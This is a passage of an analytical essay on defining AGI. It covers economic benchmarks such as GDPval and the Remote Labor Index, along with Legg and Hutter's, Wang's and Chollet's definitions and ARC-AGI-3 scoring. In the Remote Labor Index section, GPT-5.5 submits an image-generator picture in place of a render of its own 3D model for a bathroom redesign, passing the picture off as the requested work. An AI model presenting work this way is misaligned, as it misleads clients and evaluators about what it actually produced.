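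Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. At launch an agent had an hour and $30 for each project. For the mid-2026 results it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $50 to $150, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work improved. The models improved too, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. An economic definition can count gains from both sources, because a client who buys an animation doesn't care whether its quality comes from the model or the harness.

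The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts on older models matched those of people, then ran it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Finding a fault in a project can take as much skill as avoiding it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, and an evaluator can discover this only by opening the model in the right software. Economic value can therefore be measured, but for now the work is slow and requires expert evaluators.

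### Why the two scores differ

RLI projects take professionals about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks. Brand and Burnham therefore gave length as one reason for the gap, along with models' general weakness at images, video and sound. The Center for AI Safety later found evidence against length as a reason, since success on the RLI stays flat or rises slightly as the professional's hours increase. Models take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

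The kind of output probably explains more. Evaluators must be able to see or hear RLI deliverables in a web browser, so the sample leans towards multimedia and excludes, for example, a website's back-end code. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, at which language models are strongest. Neither is a random sample of digital work, and a model's score depends heavily on which kind of work the testers favoured.

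Both tests also supply the context that an employee would have to find. Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out, for instance, where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. RLI briefs are also complete, but this is more realistic for freelancers, who often know little about a client beyond the brief.

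If a partner at the invented law firm wrote up Tuesday's contract as a GDPval task, the request would explain how the firm reads indemnities, because the rules require the full context. The model would then do excellent work, and its failure to remember Monday wouldn't lower its score, so a test of this design can't distinguish a model that learns from one that doesn't.

The research organisation Epoch AI came closer to ordinary employment by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the same tools as the staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points. In an earlier attempt by one researcher to automate his own job, the models had failed every task. The new figure is a large advance, but it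 includes partial credit, so a person would still have to find and finish what the models missed.

That colleague's time can absorb most of the benefit. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional saves by trying the model once, reviewing the result and doing the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the professional's own time for the task, M the model's time, R the time for the review, and w the probability that the model's work is better than the professional's. The expected time is

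T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39%. T is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves the professional about a tenth of the time. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the professional would have needed about 464 minutes, longer than without the model. The formula somewhat understates the time models save, because human work needs reviewing too. It also leaves out the damage that failures can do, and experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

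A job involves more than completing tasks. Someone has to notice that a task needs doing, ask the client what he meant and deal with the consequences. GDPval excludes work that depends on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software, and the RLI excludes projects that require direct client contact. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

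Neither test includes physical work. American employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, of which about $3 trillion goes to workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval. A model could therefore win every comparison in GDPval without being tested on the work that earns most of those wages. It might well do some of that work, since plenty of it is desk work, but its GDPval score can't show whether it outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work.

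### An economy that moves

GDPval chose its occupations by their wages in May 2024, but wages change, partly because of capable machines. In a hypothetical economy, employers pay 40 for clerical work, 20 for coding and 40 for care. A machine outperforms people at clerical work and coding but not at care. Competition between the machine's suppliers cuts the price of clerical work and coding by 90%, while the quantity of every kind of work stays the same.

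| | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 40 | 4 |
| Coding | 20 | 2 |
| Care | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |
| Share at which the machine outperforms people | 60% | 13% |

The machine outperformed people at most economically valuable work in the old economy but doesn't in the new one, even though it has lost no ability. Its success made its work so cheap that this work no longer makes up most of the economically valuable work.

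A fall in price much smaller than 90% would have the same effect. At a fall of one third, the machine's work is worth 40, the same as care, and any further fall takes its share below half. The assumption of fixed quantities leaves out the extra work people would buy at a lower price. But after a 90% fall, they would have to buy nearly seven times as much clerical work and coding before the machine passed again. If care workers' wages also rose, as they may when everything else gets cheaper, people would have to buy even more.

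People would meanwhile move into care and into occupations that don't exist yet. Discussing the RLI, Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, compared the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of human comparative advantage, meaning the work people do best relative to machines. If human comparative advantage grows as fast as AI's capabilities, a definition that uses current prices may set a threshold that no machine stays above for long.

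The natural reply is to fix a base year, as forecasters do when they name the economic roles of 2025. If the wages of that year also supply the weights, the machine in the example passes for good. GDPval in effect has a base year already. Mazeika and colleagues use the same idea in a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of a fixed bundle of projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, lowest AI cost) / Σ human cost

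The sums run over all the projects. If no AI system completes a project, its AI cost counts as infinite, so the formula uses the human cost. If three projects cost $100 each and an AI system can do one of them acceptably for $10, the bundle costs $210 instead of $300, and autoflation is 30%. The formula keeps the original human prices, so a later collapse in the market price of one project doesn't reduce its weight.

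Any base year is somewhat arbitrary, and an old one can give absurd results. In 1800 most people worked on the land, so with 1800 as the base year, a fleet of self-driving farm machines might count as AGI even if it could do nothing else. With 2025 as the base year, we could make the same mistake about desk work without noticing, because desk work seems to us like the natural place to look for intelligence. A list of occupations fixed in the base year also leaves out every occupation that appears later, including those that people invent because machines have taken over the old ones.

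Even so, a definition of AGI needs to use prices from a fixed base year. Otherwise, whether a machine counts as AGI depends on the labour market, and the same machine can qualify in January but not in December. Current prices are still the right ones for a government that wants to know how many people machines can replace today, but that is a question about the economy, and defining a kind of machine should not require answering it.

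### Whether AGI would be a milestone

A base year makes an economic definition stable, but it doesn't show that meeting the definition would matter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it would not, because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the consequences were immediate. They expect AGI to have no observable threshold and no sudden effect on the world.

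Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about AGI because of its presumed impact, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties only partly determine its impact. Before a capable model changes an industry, companies have to build products around it, train people to use them and reorganise their work, and lawmakers have to adapt the rules. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. A model's impact is therefore still undecided when it is released, and nobody can infer it from the model's test results. They conclude that people could identify AGI in any sense that matters only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

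In *The Daily Scrape*, Orrell (2026) summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which 78% of surveyed firms report using AI. Their executives report that it had close to zero net effect on employment over the preceding three years. They estimate that it added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the same period, and expect 0.6 over the next three years. But these are executives' own estimates, and for most of the period their firms were using models much weaker than those of late 2026. The survey shows that firms can adopt AI widely well before it has large effects, but it can't show how quickly effects would follow from a machine that did most jobs better than people.

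A defender of economic definitions can accept all of this about diffusion. The Charter requires systems that "outperform humans", which is a claim about ability, and a machine may be able to outperform people at work it isn't used for. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper that set out the scale from "emerging" to "superhuman", Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should concern what a system could do and should not require deployment. GDPval measures ability directly for a similar reason. Patwardhan and colleagues also cite the decades that electricity and computers took to spread, and infer that adoption and growth figures lag too far behind ability to give early warning.

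The reply works for definitions based on ability, but not for those based on results, such as "transformative AI" or a requirement that a system has earned some sum. It also doesn't justify inferring that mass unemployment is near from the fact that a model meets the Charter's definition, and that inference is what makes the definition attractive.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask for too much when they require a useful threshold to be visible and sudden. Governments use the official poverty line to decide whom to help, even though nothing happens to a family on the day its income falls below the line, and statisticians could have drawn it a little higher or lower. A threshold set as a percentage of the work of 2025 could likewise trigger inspections or unemployment insurance, as long as nobody mistakes it for a natural boundary.

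How long AI takes to spread may also depend on the system itself. Much of the delay with electricity came from rebuilding factories around it. An AI system that could join a firm and learn its habits as a new employee does would require less rebuilding. Present models do this poorly, and it is disputed whether skills trained in advance could ever replace learning on the job. If they can't, a model might technically meet the economic definition and still spread slowly.

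### Human-level and economy-level AI

Economic definitions treat valuable work as evidence of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* separates the two and uses a single well-educated person as its standard. It leaves out "specialized economically valuable know-how", and it calls the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people superhuman, since no individual has them. Hendrycks, who co-wrote it, is also a senior author of the RLI paper, which measures AI against the remote economy.

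A machine with one gifted person's abilities would miss OpenAI's threshold. A model can also do well at paid work while lacking an ability that nearly every person has. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, yet experts preferred its work to an experienced professional's in 39% of GDPval comparisons.

The best defence of economic value as a measure of intelligence is that nobody could master the know-how of a whole economy without general ability. This is a fair inference about people. A law degree is some evidence of a graduate's capacity to learn, because she had only a few years and a limited amount of reading to learn the law. An employer who hires her expects that she could also learn tax or shipping. A language model has been trained on far more legal text than any lawyer has read. Its success at legal work shows that it has acquired the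 skill, but doesn't alone show how much text it needed or what it could learn next.

The inference gets stronger as the work gets more varied and less like the training data. If a single system did well in all 44 occupations, and then in several hundred more that its developers had not prepared it for, its success would be hard to explain by stored answers. Economic performance is therefore evidence of generality when the work is varied and new to the system, but a total in dollars or percentages of wages doesn't measure how varied or new the work was.

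### What prices leave out

People do many intelligent things that earn nothing, such as noticing that a friend is upset, settling a quarrel between relatives, learning the guitar for pleasure and finding their way home by an unfamiliar route. An economic definition counts these abilities only if somebody pays for them. *Levels of AGI* raises the same difficulty with the Charter's definition, noting that abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may lack a well-defined economic value.

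Even where people do pay, the price doesn't measure the intelligence involved, because wages depend on scarcity. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or clear a cluttered table, so these abilities earn little, however hard they are to build into a machine. Models did far better on GDPval than on RLI, although the GDPval tasks used for scoring average about $54 an hour at ordinary wages and the average RLI project paid about $22 an hour.

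Defenders can answer that paid work usually requires the same abilities people use without pay. Nurses notice distress, mediators settle quarrels and comedians need to understand jokes. A machine that outperformed people at all paid work would need nearly every ability on the list. Statisticians can also estimate the value of unpaid housework from the cost of hiring somebody to do it, and a definition could include that estimate in its total.

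OpenAI's threshold of "most" work is too low to make this answer convincing. A machine can meet it while lacking the abilities needed for 40% of the work, and it will tend to lack the same abilities everywhere. If it can't handle people face to face, for example, it can't nurse, teach small children or comfort a relative. A threshold of 95% of paid work, including physical work, would make the answer convincing.

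### Who chooses the threshold

The companies that build AI systems also choose definitions and publish scores, and they have money at stake. A company that declares AGI may attract investors, customers and staff. One that has promised AGI within a few years may have a lot to lose by admitting that AGI has not arrived. A company can also have an interest in AGI not being declared, as Microsoft did while its rights depended on the $100 billion threshold.

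Such interests can easily influence claims based on economic definitions, because the results depend so much on the sample of work. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons on GDPval outright. A developer that accepted GDPval as a fair sample of work could have claimed that its model outperformed professionals at most of it. On the RLI in the same month, the best system failed about 24 projects out of 25. Both claims would have been accurate for their own samples, but a developer could have chosen to publicize only the favorable one.

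A developer's interest in the result doesn't make its definition wrong, and researchers whose careers depend on some other approach to AI have interests too. OpenAI behaved better with GDPval than a cynic would expect. It published results in which a competitor's model came first, described what the tasks leave out and released 220 of them for others to use. The remedy for the conflict of interest is for somebody other than the developer to choose the work, the year and the pass mark before the model exists, and to keep most of the tasks secret. The RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason. Economic definitions suit this kind of outside test rather well, since experienced professionals can judge a contract or an animation without knowing anything about AI.

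### Ability and process

Even if independent testers did all this and a model passed, some critics would object to how it had passed. A model asked to play chess, for example, might download a chess program and copy its moves. It would beat every human player, but many people would feel that it hadn't shown any intelligence at chess. Much of a model's paid work might similarly rely on stored patterns and external tools instead of understanding.

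Morris and colleagues answer with another principle from *Levels of AGI*, that definitions should concern capabilities, not processes. *Unsocial Intelligence* also recommends neutrality about processes, and Morris and colleagues extend the principle to consciousness. It makes practical sense because testers can observe what a system does far more easily than they can establish whether it understands. People also still get credit for results they reach with the help of calculators, reference books and colleagues, and a client who wants a chess game won gets that result whatever the method.

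The principle can be used to defend economic definitions against objections about understanding and consciousness, but not against the objection that they ignore learning, because learning is also a capability. Testers can measure it without any theory of what goes on inside a system, by giving the system an unfamiliar job and comparing its work at the start with its work after a month of practice. *Levels of AGI* includes learning new skills among the abilities a general system should have.

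## Intelligence defined as the ability to learn new skills

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing suggested that researchers could program a simulation of a child's mind and educate it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. He wrote that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be easy to write. Researchers would try one child machine after another and keep the best learners. Turing expected this to be faster than evolution because the experimenters could use their judgement.

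Turing thought that rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly, so the machine also had to accept instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

Turing distinguished what a system starts with from what it learns. Later definitions of intelligence make the same distinction, though Turing was not defining intelligence. These definitions disagree about whether the amount of experience a system needs to learn matters.

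### Reward across every environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter took up this disagreement in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A young child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Whether the child is as intelligent as the adult depends on how long we are willing to wait for results. Solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, while solving it eventually may take only patience, since a machine can try a vast number of answers. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula:

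Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π, summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is any rule that picks the next action based on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V_μ^π is the expected total reward that π collects in μ over all time. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

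K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

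Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is its expected reward added up over all these environments, with simpler environments counting more. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation has a higher Υ, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can do well in most of them only by learning, although the formula has no term for learning.

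How much learning speed matters depends on the environment. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every round, and another that earns 0.2 in each of the first 80 rounds while it explores and 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer overtakes after round 640. A common way to compare such agents is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the result depends on the rate chosen. Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward in each environment to 1. Rewards therefore have to shrink or run out eventually, and the environment itself determines how much an agent loses by learning late.

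Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to approximate it and called it "only asymptotically computable". The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter consider the difference between reasonable languages small, but even a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal seems to me a real weakness of the measure. Preferring simple hypotheses may be sensible, but that doesn't mean success in simple environments shows more intelligence than success in complicated ones, such as a hospital.

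### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Adapting means using past experience to deal with the future. "Insufficient" covers three conditions. The system has fixed memory and processing power. New tasks can arrive at any moment, each with its own time limit. The content of its tasks and experience is unrestricted, so something new can always contradict its existing beliefs.

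Wang's definition has no formula or score. It excludes a program that sorts lists perfectly, because the program has all the knowledge and time it needs and learns nothing from the lists it sorts. It also excludes Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which has the highest possible intelligence under Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the best action. This would take unlimited computation, and Wang holds that a system with unlimited resources has no need of intelligence.

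Wang's restriction is attractive because every person and machine works within limits. But it specifies only the conditions under which a system must learn, and does not rank two systems that both meet them.

### Skill for the information given

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects that developers can buy as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it is given. For a required level of skill, the formula is:

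I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | A task within the chosen scope, such as learning one game |
| θ_T | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω_T | The value the evaluator places on reaching that level |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level |
| P_C | The probability of that curriculum |
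| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far the task goes beyond what the training shows |
| P | Priors: the relevant information the system starts with |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information it receives during training |

Chollet defines GD, P and E in terms of program length. H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(Sol | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when X is already available.

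GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

IS₀ is the system before training, ISₜ is the system at step t, and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. TrainSol is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training.

P is the share of the solution that the system has from the start. GD is the share still missing when both the initial system and TrainSol are available. (Chollet's wording just before the formula describes the opposite, the share that the initial system and TrainSol explain.) A task is difficult in Chollet's sense when the simplest rule that fits the training examples is not enough for later ones. For example, a system might learn in training that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but fails if −0.1 later turns out to be "true".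 A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

E measures the relevant information that is new to the system at each step. Information the system fails to absorb counts again if the system receives it again. Noise and repetition of what the system already knows do not count.

H is the same measure of complexity as K, so nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either. He offers it as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He argues that people's abilities suit human problems, so researchers should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. He considers the choice of those tasks subjective.

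### Ten hours and ten thousand hours

Suppose two systems reach the same score at a new game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 10,000. The definition in OpenAI's Charter doesn't distinguish between them at that point, because it concerns what a system can do, not how it learned to do it.

Under universal intelligence, the difference between the two systems' scores depends on how long the game keeps giving rewards. If the game lasts 1,000 hours and gives a reward of 1/1,000 for each hour of competent play, the 10-hour system can score 0.99 and the 10,000-hour system scores 0. If it lasts ten million hours and gives 1/10,000,000 an hour, they can score 0.999999 and 0.999. The formula then multiplies both scores by the game's weight, which is small for a complicated game, so a single such game barely affects Υ.

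Wang's definition includes both systems if they learned with limited resources and could have faced any kind of task. Only one of them would adapt within a 100-hour deadline, but the definition doesn't set one.

To apply Chollet's formula, assume that the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, that both systems start with 100 of those bits and are certain to succeed, and that GD is 0.5. P is then 0.1 for each. The 10-hour system absorbs all the relevant information it receives from the game, so it receives the other 900 bits once and its E is 0.9. The 10,000-hour system absorbs only a thousandth of the relevant information it receives, so it must receive about 900,000 bits to absorb 900, and its E is about 900.

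10-hour system: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5

10,000-hour system: 0.5 / (0.1 + 900) ≈ 0.00056

On this task, the 10-hour system is about 900 times as intelligent. But Chollet's formula doesn't include time. If the slower system had absorbed everything the first time and taken longer only because its computer was a thousand times slower, its E would also be 0.9 and the two systems would score the same. Chollet mentions time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include.

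A third system, with the complete game built in, makes the contrast between the formulas clearer.

| Definition | 10 hours against 10,000 | System with the game built in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No difference | No difference |
| Legg and Hutter | Large or tiny, depending on when the rewards run out | Earns the most |
| Wang | No difference, if both learned within limits | Does not qualify if it can't adapt |
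| Chollet | Large, if the slower system missed information | Scores 0, because its GD is 0 |

### A test made of unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turned his idea into a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of 135 new video games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and has to find out by trying things.

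The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, space, motion and creatures with goals that people probably have from birth. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

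An AI system's score for a level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. (The printed formula squares the maximum too, but the text gives 115%.) If the baseline is 10 actions and a system uses 100, it scores 1%. If it uses 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so a system that finishes only three levels of a five-level game can get at most 40% for that game. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. If people needed as many actions as the 10-hour system above, that system would score 100% and the 10,000-hour one would score nothing.

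The number of actions takes the place of Chollet's E. It is a rough substitute, because one action may reveal the whole mechanism of a game while the next fifty reveal nothing. Thinking time does not affect the score. The score also has no term for priors, so the test depends on games being new enough that prior knowledge helps little.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so the paper's report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level and became the median in April. The median includes only people who completed the level, and the forum user momom2 objects to leaving out those who failed. The objection is fair if the baseline is meant to define "human-level".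 In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a lower human figure, but the estimate is based on ARC Prize's gameplay logs.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50% by the revised method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.20%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's next major model reached 30.16% on 24 July. A system could get about that score by finishing every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions, or by matching people on some games and failing the rest, so the score doesn't mean that the model solved 30% of the games. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending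 on the harness.

### How much a system knew beforehand

A score for efficient learning can be misleading if a system already contained much of what it appeared to learn. Suppose that developers had secretly built in 800 bits of the 1,000-bit solution. The system would need only 200 more and might learn the game in two hours instead of ten, so an evaluator who counted only hours or actions would rank it above the ten-hour system. In Chollet's formula, its P would be 0.8 and its E 0.2, which again add up to 1. But its GD could be at most 0.2, because only 200 bits were missing at the start. Its score would therefore be 0.2 or less, compared with 0.5 for the ten-hour system.

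Nobody knows how to do this subtraction for a language model. Its priors include everything relevant in its training data, which may contain something like the test. In ARC Prize's earlier tests, the player infers a rule from a few examples of small coloured grids, encoded as numbers. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Claude Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on the original test, but that score doesn't show how much of its skill came from practice on similar puzzles.

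People can also put prior knowledge into the harness. A research team at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. With it, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0.0% on a further game. The foundation keeps harnesses designed for the test off its official leaderboard to avoid crediting a machine with what its engineers worked out.

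Human priors are just as hard to count. ARC-AGI-3 players need to see that a patch of cells is one object and that it has moved, which people do without effort. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level. The copies were not exact, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and finishing a level is easier than finishing it efficiently. Even so, part of the gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-3 probably comes from differences in their priors about visual grids rather than in how well they learn.

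Chollet lists the permitted priors, keeps them close to what people are born with, and treats a system that lacks some of them as disadvantaged. This makes comparisons fairer, but they then measure efficiency relative to a human starting point, and the ranking would change with a different list.

### The able slow learner

A person may need three times as long as her classmates to learn anatomy and still become the best surgeon among them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet partly allows for this in a second version of his formula, which uses the highest skill a system can reach instead of a fixed level, so the surgeon's eventual skill counts. But if the 10,000-hour system eventually became twice as skilled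 as the 10-hour one, with the rest of the example unchanged, its score would still be about 450 times lower.

Machines make the problem worse, because developers can copy them. Ten thousand copies of a slow learner could each play for an hour and pool what they recorded, which might produce an excellent player by the evening. Slow learning hardly matters to anyone who wants the result when experience is this easy to get, but it matters a great deal when experience is scarce. Nobody can arrange 10,000 hours of practice on a disease that twelve people have, or on a type of lawsuit that became possible last month.

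I think ability and efficiency are separate properties, and a definition of AGI should set a requirement for each. ARC Prize's definition does this: it requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and to do so as efficiently as a human. A machine that could learn everything, but slowly, would meet only the ability requirement, though it might still do most of the world's paid work.

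### Whether people are general learners

Chollet and ARC Prize both use human learning as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human learning is general at all. They argue that evolution gave people the abilities they needed to survive, and that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice what we can't do. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a fairly ordinary program beats him.

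Chollet had already made much the same point in 2019, with a better example. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Human skill at planning routes evidently depends on what our ancestors needed to do.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

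They are right about the limits but infer too much from them. They call it a contradiction when Chollet describes human intelligence as "general" in a limited sense, but the word is often used that way, as in "general practitioner", a doctor who doesn't treat every disease. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. That average gives every problem equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more, so a learner that expects simple patterns can do better than others. The theorem therefore isn't the reason Υ fails as a practical test. It fails because nobody can compute it.

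Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also acquire useful skills that people lack. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, so they would prefer the 10-hour system to the 10,000-hour one. Removing the human limit on scope is an improvement for anyone who wants machines to do what people can't. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, just as somebody has to decide which are economically valuable. And a measure of speed that doesn't account for priors would favour a system whose developers had prepared it for the test.

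### Who does the learning

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which proposes machines that organise their own learning. It begins with the example of a toddler with a new toy. The toddler may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what the toy could do, and switches between these without help. An AI model relies on engineers to collect and clean the data, choose what the model should predict or be rewarded for, and decide the order of training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write that the model learns "essentially nothing" after its release.

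Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two kinds and add a controller. System A learns by observation. At six months, for example, babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces because those are what they see. System B learns by action, as children do when they roll, crawl and wobble their way to walking. Observation uses huge amounts of data, but it doesn't show the learner what to look at next and often can't separate causes from coincidences. Action can reveal causes but takes a great many attempts. If System A supplies a compact description of the world, System B has fewer possibilities to try. System M, the controller, sets when the learner watches, when it acts and which data it learns from. They would develop System M and the starting states of A and B by a process modelled on evolution, much as Turing wanted to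 search for a good child machine.

The argument from child development shows that a learner can manage its own education, but not that every general intelligence has to. Dupoux and colleagues mainly defend autonomous learning as a way to make AI reliable when the world differs from the training data. "Essentially nothing" is also too strong if in-context learning counts, because Claude Opus 5 works out the rules of unexplained games while its weights stay fixed.

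Chollet's framework helps to locate the disagreement by separating an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, a training procedure produces a network that plays one game. The procedure is the intelligent system, and the frozen network is only its product. At the invented law firm, credit for the model's knowledge of contracts would therefore go to its training, including the engineers who ran it. On Monday afternoon, however, the model itself learned how the firm reads indemnities. ARC-AGI-3 measures this second kind of learning, which takes place while the model is in use.

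### Learning without keeping

Even learning within one game requires a system to retain information for a while. In *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on ARC-AGI-3, agents have to carry what they infer on one level of a game to the next. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model had to interpret the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its weights were the same in both cases, so much of what looked like poor learning was poor memory caused by the harness.

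But that memory needs to last only until the game ends. The human testers played each game once, and ARC Prize scores machines on games they have not seen before. If both replayed a game a week later, the person would probably finish in fewer actions than before. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window would have to discover everything again, but its original score would not reflect that. Chollet's formula has the same limitation because he assumed, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors. He notes that the formula could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime.

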